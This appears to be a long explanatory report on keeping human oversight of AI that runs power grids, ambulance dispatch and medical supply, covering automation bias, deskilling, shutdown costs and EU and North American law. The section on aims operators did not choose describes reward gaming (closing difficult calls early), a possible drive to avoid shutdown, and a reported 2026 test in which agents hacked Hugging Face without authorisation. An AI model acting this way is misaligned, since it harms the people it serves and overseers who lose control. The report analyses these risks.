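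Even an alert supervisor may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a computer is used because it can weigh more factors than a person, the supervisor can't repeat its calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the computer is used because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, so it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". One remedy is to make the computer work by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

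Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the compressor in a vaccine store is wearing out, the controller runs it longer and the temperature stays at 5 °C. The screen looks normal until the compressor can't keep up, and by then there may be little time to move the stock. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual behaviour early.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. But simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving as well as set responses.

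### Why a person in the loop misses errors

Supervisors can miss an error because they have lost track of the situation, trust the machine too much, or are tired of approving things, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Situation awareness means noticing and understanding what matters in one's surroundings. In the heatwave, an engineer who has spent the afternoon watching software manage the grid may not know that two lines near the vaccine store are already out of service. When the software fails, the engineer has to find this out before doing anything useful.

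Automation bias can affect an engineer who has all the facts. Suppose the software proposes cutting off North district. The engineer has read a message on the next screen saying that the vaccine store there has fuel for only an hour, but assumes that the software has taken this into account. A related problem is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own.

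Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, and it can affect even a person who distrusts the machine. A single engineer who had to approve each of Britain's balancing actions, at one every 13 seconds, would face about 2,200 requests in an eight-hour shift and would soon be approving them without reading them.

An engineer who has lost track of the grid needs to take part in decisions earlier, because a better explanation of the final proposal may come too late. To counter automation bias, a control room can ask engineers to record their own choice before they see the software's. But this slows every decision, so applying it to 2,200 requests would worsen approval fatigue. Grouping requests into batches, as the British platform does, reduces the fatigue but also reduces the attention each action gets.

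### What happens when the automation fails

Researchers combined the results of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. For each result they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation improves performance and −1 if every increase worsens it.

More automation generally helped while it worked, with an average correlation of +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task themselves, those who had worked with more automation generally did worse (−0.34). They also tended to have lower situation awareness (−0.29), though this last result varied between experiments.

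The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from six experiments at most, so its exact size is unreliable. But it is still a reason to prefer tools that set out several options, as GridOptions does, wherever engineers may have to take over at short notice.

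Most of the participants were students, and a few hours in a laboratory can't reproduce years in a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the same 18 experiments and have reservations about using such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they believe differ in kind from simple ones. Experienced engineers might cope better than students because they know the grid, or worse because they have learned to trust software that has been reliable for years.

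Trials in working control rooms are rare. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts measured whether dispatchers used the alerts, but not how well they could work after losing them.

### Skill loss among doctors

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

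The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

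A fall of a fifth within months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study can't establish that. It didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could explain the result. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

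Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrow visual task. Working out why a grid's voltage is rising takes a different kind of skill, which may fade faster or more slowly. The Polish result is a reason to measure how well control-room staff work without their software, but it doesn't show how much skill they would lose.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on AI agents

Language-model agents may be harder to supervise than earlier automation because they produce so much to read. Within a minute, an agent might write a plan, call a dozen tools and revise the plan twice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to such agents and argue that supervising them weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires.

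Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites for its main claims varies in strength:

- **People rely too much on AI suggestions.** This rests partly on experiments. Some of these also found that making people think before they see the AI's answer reduces the problem, although users may like such systems less.
- **Extended use of AI weakens skills.** The support includes the Polish colonoscopy study, which is observational, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay isn't supervision, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person would catch.
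- **Supervising agents is tedious, and people take shortcuts.** Here the paper draws on research into how software developers work with coding agents, and on personal accounts that include a blog post and an anonymous comment on Reddit. Developers often assume, for example, that an agent will do what its plan describes.
- **Poor supervision can make the agents worse.** This is a hypothesis. If tired people approve whatever reads well, and a company trains its next model on those approvals, the model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

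A direct test would measure whether people who supervise agents catch fewer planted errors after several months than they did at the start. Mitchell and colleagues report no such test. Their argument is plausible, since each step resembles something researchers have seen elsewhere, but its conclusion about agents remains unproven.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that is still changing. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Engineers might learn which of an agent's actions to check closely, especially if mistakes show up quickly, as they often do on a grid.

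### When the AI is better than the person

People who argue for human approval usually assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. A *g* of 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

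Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. People with the AI reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In a bird recognition test, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

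The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. Still, the agreement with the earlier work is reassuring because the two sets of studies barely overlap.

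Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person review all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. That finding was exploratory, and only three experiments in the earlier analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to be conclusive. In a power cut, software might calculate which circuits could be switched off to relieve the overload, and an engineer with access to the hospitals' reports might choose among them.

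These experiments mostly measure average performance, but a control-room supervisor is there mainly for rare failures. Having a person work with the AI could be worthwhile even if the pair does slightly worse on an ordinary day, as long as it prevents one regional blackout. The laboratory results are therefore evidence against routine human approval of decisions that AI makes better, but they can't show who should guard against a disaster.

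### Overrides that are mostly wrong

As software improves, human supervision can look useless even if the supervisor is as good as before. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 1% are wrong. An operator catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the good ones. The share of overrides that are right is:

*h* × *e* / [*h* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)]

Here *e* is the software's error rate, *h* is the share of errors that the operator catches, and *f* is the share of good recommendations that the operator rejects.

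| Per 1,000 recommendations | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 1 |
| Errors that the operator catches | 6 | 0.6 |
| Good recommendations that the operator rejects | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 23% | 3% |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 0.4 |

The operator performs equally well in both columns, but with the better software, about 97 of every 100 overrides are mistakes. A manager who reviews the overrides will see delays and unnecessary costs, while the accidents the operator prevented never appear in any record. The obvious way to save money is to stop letting the operator override the software, or to eliminate the job.

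Counting mistakes makes the case for removal look even stronger. Without the operator, the better software makes one mistake per 1,000 recommendations. With the operator, there are about 20, nearly all of them needless overrides. But the two kinds of mistake may have very different costs. If a needless override costs *C* on average and an error that the operator catches would have cost *L*, the operator is worth having, leaving wages and delays aside, when

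*h* × *e* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *C*

The operator is worth having only if *L* is more than 3.3 times *C* when 1% of recommendations are wrong, or more than about 33 times *C* when 0.1% are wrong. On the grid, a needless override may only mean buying slightly more expensive electricity for half an hour, while a wrong recommendation could black out a city, so the operator could be worth having even if only 3% of overrides were right.

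The remaining errors may also be the most harmful. Developers can most easily correct errors that happen often, because they have many examples. The rest tend to come from unusual conditions, such as a record heatwave combined with a failed power line, when a mistake does the most damage. A 90% drop in the error rate may therefore reduce expected harm by less than 90%.

However, the operator may not keep catching 60% of errors. People notice rare problems less reliably than common ones, and the remaining errors may be as hard for a person to recognise as for the software. If the operator caught only 30%, *L* would have to be about 67 times *C*. Keeping an operator who has stopped noticing errors would add cost and give false reassurance.

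The people running a control room can therefore decide sensibly only if they know *h*, and they can't work it out from the number of overrides, as with organs offered out of sequence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. A planted error must never reach a real switch. Bainbridge also warned against adding artificial failures to a computer to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. A simulator would avoid both problems, but operators who know they are being tested may pay closer attention than usual.

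### The case for letting the machine act

People cause disasters too. In 2003 an analyst forgot to return a grid-monitoring program to automatic mode, and in 2025 Spanish operators ran out of time to switch equipment by hand. A fair comparison is between the machine's errors and those of real people, who may be tired, distracted or in a hurry.

Bainbridge accepted part of this argument. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time, but were less effective under time pressure. For failures that develop within seconds, she called for reliable automatic responses, whatever they cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

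Removing people to avoid their errors also removes their ability to improvise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises workplace safety specialists for treating variation in how people work mainly as a liability. According to the paper, few of their usual solutions, such as training, procedures and automation, would work without this variation. The same freedom to depart from routine allowed staff to phone gas companies during the Texas storm and an analyst to forget a setting in 2003, so a rule that prevents such lapses may also prevent useful improvisation.

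Approval also takes time. Suppose a dispatcher checks the computer's choice of ambulance for 1,000 urgent calls, delaying each response by 30 seconds. If the delays cause one extra death and the dispatcher corrects six wrong choices, approval prevents more deaths than it causes only if more than one in six of those errors would have been fatal. If the computer improves and the dispatcher corrects only 0.6 errors per 1,000 calls, approval causes more deaths than it prevents, even if every one of those errors would have been fatal.

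These figures are invented, but they show why the answer for ambulances can differ from the answer for the grid. Sending the wrong ambulance usually harms one patient, which limits how much harm each check can prevent. A wrong instruction to the grid can harm millions of people, which can justify a check that rarely finds an error. That limit for ambulances no longer holds if one fault misdirects the whole fleet, so somebody still has to watch for patterns across calls.

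### Decisions that leave time for review

A person can usefully review a decision only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it, choose an alternative and carry it out. Understanding usually takes the longest. Ten minutes may be plenty for an engineer who has followed the grid all afternoon, but too little for one who has just walked in.

Supervision also depends on whether people can reverse the decision. A dispatcher can redirect an ambulance that is already on the road, so the computer can send it at once and a person can check the decision afterwards. If a decision causes vaccines to spoil, checking it afterwards is too late to save them.

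| Decision in the heatwave | Time before serious harm | Useful human role |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect customers as the frequency collapses | Seconds | Choose the thresholds and protected circuits beforehand |
| Send an ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest | Seconds | Check while the ambulance is on its way, and redirect it if necessary |
| Choose which district loses power at five o'clock | Perhaps half an hour | Compare the options and choose one |
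| Move the vaccine stock | About an hour | Approve the plan after phoning the store |
| Set how much an ambulance delay counts against spoiled vaccines | Months | Debate and decide before any emergency |

Bainbridge described another group of decisions, between the first and third rows, where people have a minute or two to respond. Operators can sometimes gain time by using a response they have practised until it is almost automatic, but only if they rehearse it often on a realistic simulator. If the response needs more steps than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them.

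A single AI system would also make many small decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000 an hour, and a supervisor needs two minutes to check one. The supervisor can check 30 an hour, or 3%. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, an eight-hour shift will have 80 errors, and a random 3% sample will include two or three of them. If 0.1% are wrong, each shift will have eight errors, and the sample will include about one every four shifts. Sampling can therefore show whether the error rate is rising, but it can't stop most individual errors. Stopping those requires limits on what the system may do and alarms on results such as the number of callers still waiting.

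The supervisor would also need to understand three services. An engineer can judge whether a power line is close to overloading but probably not whether a hospital can spare its intravenous fluids. Three specialists could each watch one service, but a decision to accept slower ambulances in return for fewer power cuts might look reasonable to the engineer and wrong to the ambulance manager. They would have to discuss it before either could approve it, which would take longer than deciding alone.

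## Could people take control back after years of delegation?

People could probably take control back if they had kept enough trained staff, manual equipment and spare stock to run the services themselves. Without these, a government could have the legal right to switch the system off but be unable to do so without causing deaths. The government might also have to take control from the few people who direct the system, or stop a system that no longer does what its operators want.

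Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it after losing any workable alternative. In the heatwave, a minister might sign the shutdown order and an engineer might reach the switch, but the order is of little use if nobody on shift has ever scheduled power plants without the system.

An earlier version of a 2025 Montana bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this duty before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The enacted text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that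 the operator write a risk management policy after the system is in use.

### How a service becomes dependent

The loss of staff can begin before the system takes over any work, if employers and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects software to run control rooms in ten years has little reason to spend five years training to work in one.

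Rebuilding a workforce takes much longer when almost nobody is left to teach. Suppose a region needs 40 grid engineers, and each engineer can train one new colleague a year. If ten remain, there will be 20 after one year and 40 after two. If only one remains, reaching 40 takes between five and six years. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which simulates a similar process, found that recovery took 2.8 times as long when the remaining capacity to relearn was 0.01 on its scale as when it was 0.25. The paper calls dependence at the lower level practically irreversible, but its time units don't correspond to years, so it can't predict how long a real control room would need.

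Manual procedures also go out of date. London's ambulance staff could return to pen and paper in 1992 because they had worked that way until nine days before the computer crashed. After ten years of using the computer, the forms and radio routines would probably have gone, along with many of the people who knew them.

Spare capacity disappears because the system makes it unnecessary. Suppose a clinic's old forecasts are typically wrong by 50 boxes of medicine a quarter (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the clinic needs a reserve of 1.65 × 50, or about 82 boxes, for a 95% chance of not running out. A better system reduces the typical error to 20 boxes, so 33 boxes give the same protection and the agency stops paying for the other 49. If the agency later switches the system off, the typical error returns to 50 boxes at once, but the reserve is still 33. The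 chance of running out rises from 5% to about 25%.

Cutting the reserve was sensible as long as the system kept running. The extra 49 boxes were insurance against losing the system, and an optimiser will cut them unless its calculation includes that risk. The same applies to old power plants that a better dispatch program rarely uses.

Contracts can increase this dependence if a supplier owns the model and the software connecting it to hospitals and substations. England's government has allowed more than a year to replace Palantir's health platform, and a system that made the decisions itself would be harder to replace. Sierra Leone's government owns its allocation system, so no supplier can withdraw it or raise the price, but the medicines agency still needs people who can maintain it.

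Managers may not notice these losses, because the service keeps working. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms which cut experienced staff can maintain their output while losing the ability to recover from trouble. The paper does not measure this directly, but such a loss would explain why ordinary performance figures can look good until the system stops.

### An accounting firm that dropped its software

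Few organisations have given up automation after relying on it for years, so the best evidence comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). In 2008 the firm adopted software that calculated how its clients' long-lasting assets, such as machinery, lost value over time, and prepared the figures for tax reports. The rules were complicated, and accountants were glad to be rid of the work.

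After seven years, managers dropped the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The accountants then found they had forgotten how to do the task by hand. One who had worked at the firm for 15 years felt unsure how to do it. The accountants had to relearn the task through slow manual work, although one said checking the figures in a spreadsheet made the whole process clearer.

*AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the human capacity it displaced. At the accounting firm, that capacity eventually returned because the work could wait and some people still understood the rules. If every accounting firm had used the same software for 30 years, there might have been nobody to ask. The study covers only one firm, relies on 25 interviews and did not measure how much the accountants' skills had declined. But it shows that managers can switch a system off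 without knowing that their staff can no longer replace it.

### Ukraine, December 2015

When attackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the electricity distributors could still work without their control systems. The attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes of each other. They disconnected 30 substations at one company for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

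CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* describes how the power companies sent staff to the substations to restore power by hand. This limited the damage, and it was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had crews who could use them. Remote control had helped the attackers. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that the companies were attractive targets partly because they could open circuit breakers remotely at many substations.

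The companies restored power, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints, according to a US government report that SANS and E-ISAC cite. The outage was also small by national standards, and restoring power was fairly simple because crews mainly had to reconnect substations that had been working that morning.

Replacing a system that makes new decisions all day would be much harder. Staff in Britain's control room take far more balancing actions than they could work out individually by hand. They could probably keep supply and demand in balance by using fewer, larger power plants at a higher cost, but only if those plants were still open. For medicines, staff would have to work out what each hospital needed, possibly from records that only the old system could read.

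### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on AI could eventually leave people unable to influence the institutions that serve them, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Governments and markets serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions also can't function without people's work.
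2. As AI does more of that work, institutions need people less. Competition pushes out organisations that keep people in roles where AI is cheaper or better.
3. People then lose bargaining power. They can't usefully threaten to strike, and they have less income to spend on the things they want.
4. The loss spreads. For example, a company that grows rich from AI can lobby the government for weaker rules.
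5. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect important decisions, and have no means of reversing this.

The closest historical parallel they give is the rentier state, which relies on revenue such as oil money instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments can give the public less attention because they depend on it less.

On the power grid, the argument applies more to engineers than to customers. A grid company that no longer needs its control-room staff can ignore their objections, but it still needs customers to pay their bills. Households would lose some of this protection if data centres became the company's main customers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for energy, and a program that rationed power by willingness to pay would cut off poor households first.

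Free medical care is a harder test for the theory. Sierra Leone's medicines agency gives drugs to small children who neither pay it nor work for it, and an ambulance service sends crews to unemployed people and foreign tourists. Law, professional duty and public opinion can therefore make an institution serve people it doesn't need. But when supplies ran short, Sierra Leone's patients had no way to make foreign donors send more medicine, which is the weakness the theory predicts.

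### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument doesn't show how everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and hold public office, and AI systems that followed their wishes would keep them informed and protect their interests. A few people would probably hold extreme power. For all humans to lose control, the AI would usually have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its operators didn't choose. Although the essay is presented as rough notes, this objection is strong. But a few people remaining in charge would not help a household without electricity.

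The same essay raises the question of why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appeared, since the process is gradual. People could do so if they saw the warning signs and still had the means to act. The accounting firm discovered its loss only after dropping the software. A hospital could discover a similar loss in its emergency procedures during a shutdown.

Jedlička (2026) raises another objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios underestimate resistance. They include feedback that makes the loss of control worse but leave out conflict, collective action and other forces that could slow or reverse it. At Stanford, for example, protests by junior doctors led the hospital to drop its vaccine formula within days. However, the hospital needed those doctors to treat its patients. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a hospital could more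 easily ignore protests by people whose work it no longer needed.

People might also use their own AI assistants to defend their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, another online essay, argues that a large company can design its AI systems to work together, while millions of personal assistants with different goals would struggle to coordinate. A patients' association with one well-funded system might reduce this disadvantage.

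### Who could withhold electricity or medicine

Whoever directs a single system could use it to punish people. Today, a minister who wanted to black out a city for voting for the opposition would need help from many people, including grid engineers and staff at the local distribution company. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. With a single system, the minister might need only two or three technicians.

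If an order needs *n* people to cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability *q*, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 10%, that chance is 12% for an order that needs 20 people and 81% for one that needs two. Real refusals aren't independent, because people may follow a colleague's example or fear losing their jobs, and a government can replace someone who refuses. But each replacement causes delay and creates another witness.

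Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about police and soldiers, who can refuse orders to act against the public. Engineers and dispatchers also act as a check on political power because their cooperation is needed, though they don't usually think of themselves that way.

Governments and utilities already hold much of this power lawfully. Grid operators can order power cuts, utilities can disconnect people who don't pay, and many governments can ration fuel or medicine in an emergency. Courts, regulators and elections limit how they use these powers, and would still exist alongside a single system. The system could also make abuse easier to prove. If an independent body kept a copy of every instruction, investigators could trace an improper order more reliably than they could reconstruct a phone call.

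The law still protects people less well when fewer staff are involved. A court may take days to act, while a patient on a ventilator may have only hours. A single system could also hide abuse. If somebody slightly lowered the weight given to one district's ambulance delays and power cuts, the district would get worse ambulance and electricity service. Each decision would look like the result of a routine calculation, so staff would have no obviously improper order to refuse.

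Public ownership would stop a private supplier from exploiting its position, but it would also give the government more power. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of problem a shifted burden, in which using one institution to control another makes people more dependent on the first.

Emergency authority can also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it repeatedly, and ended it two years later only after making some of the powers permanent by law. Delegation to an AI system could last for more practical reasons. If a government stopped requiring human approval during a three-month crisis and extended the arrangement for five years, the people who used to give approval would have moved to other jobs. An expiry date would be little use unless somebody had kept paying and training them.

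### Aims that the operators did not choose

A system could also escape control without anyone misusing it. Developers train AI on measurable goals, and these can differ from what people want. A system rewarded for reducing the number of callers waiting for an ambulance might learn to close difficult calls early. More worryingly, Sienicki and Sienicki note that continuing to operate can help a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable system might act to avoid being switched off. They stress that not every capable AI would do this, since it depends on the system and its constraints.

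During a security test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked or authorised them to attack the company. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported on the incident in August. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

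The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to keep capable agents within the limits it intended. It is much weaker evidence about software built to run infrastructure, because the agents were general-purpose systems in a test of hacking skills. A conventional dispatch program only calculates outputs for power plants and has no hacking tools. The incident also doesn't show that agents would try to keep control of a grid or resist being switched off.

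However, a system that coordinated three sectors would probably need more than a dispatch program. It would have to read messages from hospitals, use many organisations' software and plan long tasks, which is work for language-model agents. The more of this work agents did, the more relevant the 2026 incident would be. An infrastructure operator could give its agents narrower tasks and less access than OpenAI's had, but it would still need to test whether those restrictions worked.

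### The cost of a shutdown

OpenAI could stop its test agents without cutting off anyone's electricity. In the heatwave, stopping a single system that runs power, medical supply and emergency response would affect all three services, some sooner than others.

| Service | What keeps working at first | When people have to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Relays and frequency response at power plants | Within minutes, to set new outputs |
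| Ambulances | Crews already on their way to patients | At the next emergency call |
| Medical supplies | Stock already in hospitals | Within hours or days, depending on the item |

Hospitals are the most exposed because they depend on the power grid, medical supply and emergency response. During a shutdown of the AI system, the people who normally send hospitals ambulances or fuel for their generators might be struggling to do their own jobs without it.

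Suppose officials suspect a serious fault but aren't sure. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *H* the harm from leaving a faulty system on, and *S* the harm from switching it off. Like moving the grain after a flood warning, a shutdown makes sense when

*p* × *H* > *S*

Suppose *H* is 100 deaths. In the system's first year, experienced staff could take over at once and a shutdown would cause two deaths, so officials should order one if they think the chance of a real fault is above 2%. Ten years later, most of those staff have left and a shutdown would cause 40 deaths, so officials should order one only if they think the chance is above 40%. Justifying a shutdown now takes much stronger evidence, even though the system may be no safer than before.

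Officials may wait even longer than this rule suggests, because the public will know whom to blame if they order a shutdown and patients die. The extra deaths from leaving a faulty system running may be spread over months and look like the result of ordinary delays or shortages. A supplier could also use the cost of a shutdown to demand a higher price when its contract is due for renewal.

Officials could sometimes take back control in stages. They could start with medical supplies, since hospitals' own stocks allow some time to correct mistakes, and keep the grid under AI management until enough engineers had retrained. This would avoid much of the harm of a sudden shutdown, but it could take years, so it would be no help if a fault in the AI were already endangering patients.

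## What does the law require people to decide?

European and North American rules require trained people to oversee certain systems and have the power to intervene, but they seldom reserve a particular decision for a person. None of the main rules deals with a single AI system that runs several services, and Europe's main law on AI probably does not cover the distribution of medical stock.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

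The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts many of its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in managing and operating the electricity supply. It also covers AI that classifies emergency calls, sends police, firefighters or ambulances, decides which calls they answer first, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Software like Copenhagen's, which listens to calls for signs of cardiac arrest, would very probably count.

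The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. No ambulance service or grid company has to comply yet. Under the 2024 text, a system already in use when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

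Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, those people must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
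- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers two parts of human control, understanding a system and overruling it, but not setting the system's goals or keeping the staff and equipment to replace it. A grid company could comply on the day it installed a system and still become dependent on the system over the next ten years.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that it doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, and that the oversight measures can include built-in limits the system can't override. Automatic load shedding by a learned controller could therefore be lawful if people had set its limits beforehand.

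The Act requires human confirmation in one area, when a system identifies a person remotely from a face or other physical feature. Two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for sending ambulances, where the delay could lead to deaths, or for planned power cuts, where there would often be time for two people to check.

The Act also gives people affected by grid decisions fewer rights than people affected by ambulance decisions. A public body that uses high-risk AI to send ambulances must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a caller whose health suffers because of a decision based on the AI's output may be entitled to an explanation. Neither rule applies to systems that count as safety components of critical infrastructure. In the heatwave, the Act might therefore entitle a family whose ambulance came late to an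 explanation, but not a family without power.

European data protection law comes closer to requiring a human decision. It restricts decisions about an individual that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person must still have safeguards, which can include human review. This might help the caller, but it would do little for a district that lost power, because choosing which circuit to cut off isn't usually a decision about an individual.

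### Is dispatch software a safety component?

It is unclear whether software that sets the output of power plants falls under Annex III. The Act's 2024 definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. If the software failed, it could overload lines and black out a city, so on this reading it qualifies as a safety component.

The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, suggest a narrower reading. They describe the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. A grid can't function for long without dispatch, so dispatch software would not count as a safety component under this description. That is an odd result for a law about dangerous failures. Recitals don't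 override the binding text, but courts use them to interpret it.

Much dispatch software may not count as AI under the Act. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation from the Act's definition of an AI system. There is a good case for excluding an ordinary economic dispatch program on this basis, but not a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

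The answer may therefore depend on how engineers divide the work. Suppose a learned program proposes the cheapest output for each plant, and separate software blocks any proposal that would overload a line. The blocking software directly protects the grid, while the learned program mostly saves money. If one learned program does both jobs, it is much harder to argue that it has no safety function. It is harder still to argue this about a program that chooses which districts to disconnect in an emergency.

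Even if the Act didn't cover control-room software, a separate EU regulation from 2017 would still require transmission operators to train and certify the staff who run the grid in real time.

### Are medical supplies covered?

Annex III doesn't mention the distribution of medicines. Its nearest entry covers AI that public authorities use to decide whether a person is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A system like Sierra Leone's, which divides boxes among clinics, doesn't assess any individual. Software can also come under the Act as a medical device, but stock-control software usually doesn't count as one.

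The boundary has some logic, because the listed uses directly affect identifiable people, but unlisted uses may harm patients too. Article 14's protection applies when software in an emergency department puts a patient too far down the queue. If software sends the last intravenous fluids to another hospital, the same patient may go without them, but probably nobody has a duty under the Act to oversee that choice.

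Organ allocation is harder to classify. A formula like Britain's Transplant Benefit Score ranks individual patients, but a waiting list for livers is not obviously emergency triage or a decision about eligibility. A simple hand-written formula like Stanford's for vaccines might also be exempt, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

European medicines law requires every wholesaler to appoint a qualified person who is responsible for meeting the conditions of its licence. That person's job is mainly to protect the quality of medicines and keep fakes out of the supply. It doesn't normally include deciding which of two hospitals gets a medicine when there isn't enough for both.

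### Certified operators in North America

NERC's standards for the North American grid are more specific about control room staff. Congress provided for mandatory standards two years after the 2003 blackout, and a serious violation can cost a company more than a million dollars a day.

Grid operators must fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. The standards define a system operator as an individual at a control centre, so software can't hold the job. Their employers must act to keep the grid reliable, if necessary by ordering plants to change their output or by cutting power to some customers. Other companies must obey the employers' instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

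Other standards deal with the kind of failure that kept the engineers in Ohio from seeing problems on the grid. Control-room staff must have the authority to approve planned maintenance on the equipment they use to monitor the grid, which makes it harder for computer staff to work on that equipment without the control room knowing. Grid operators must also have a monitor that warns control-room staff if the alarm software stops working.

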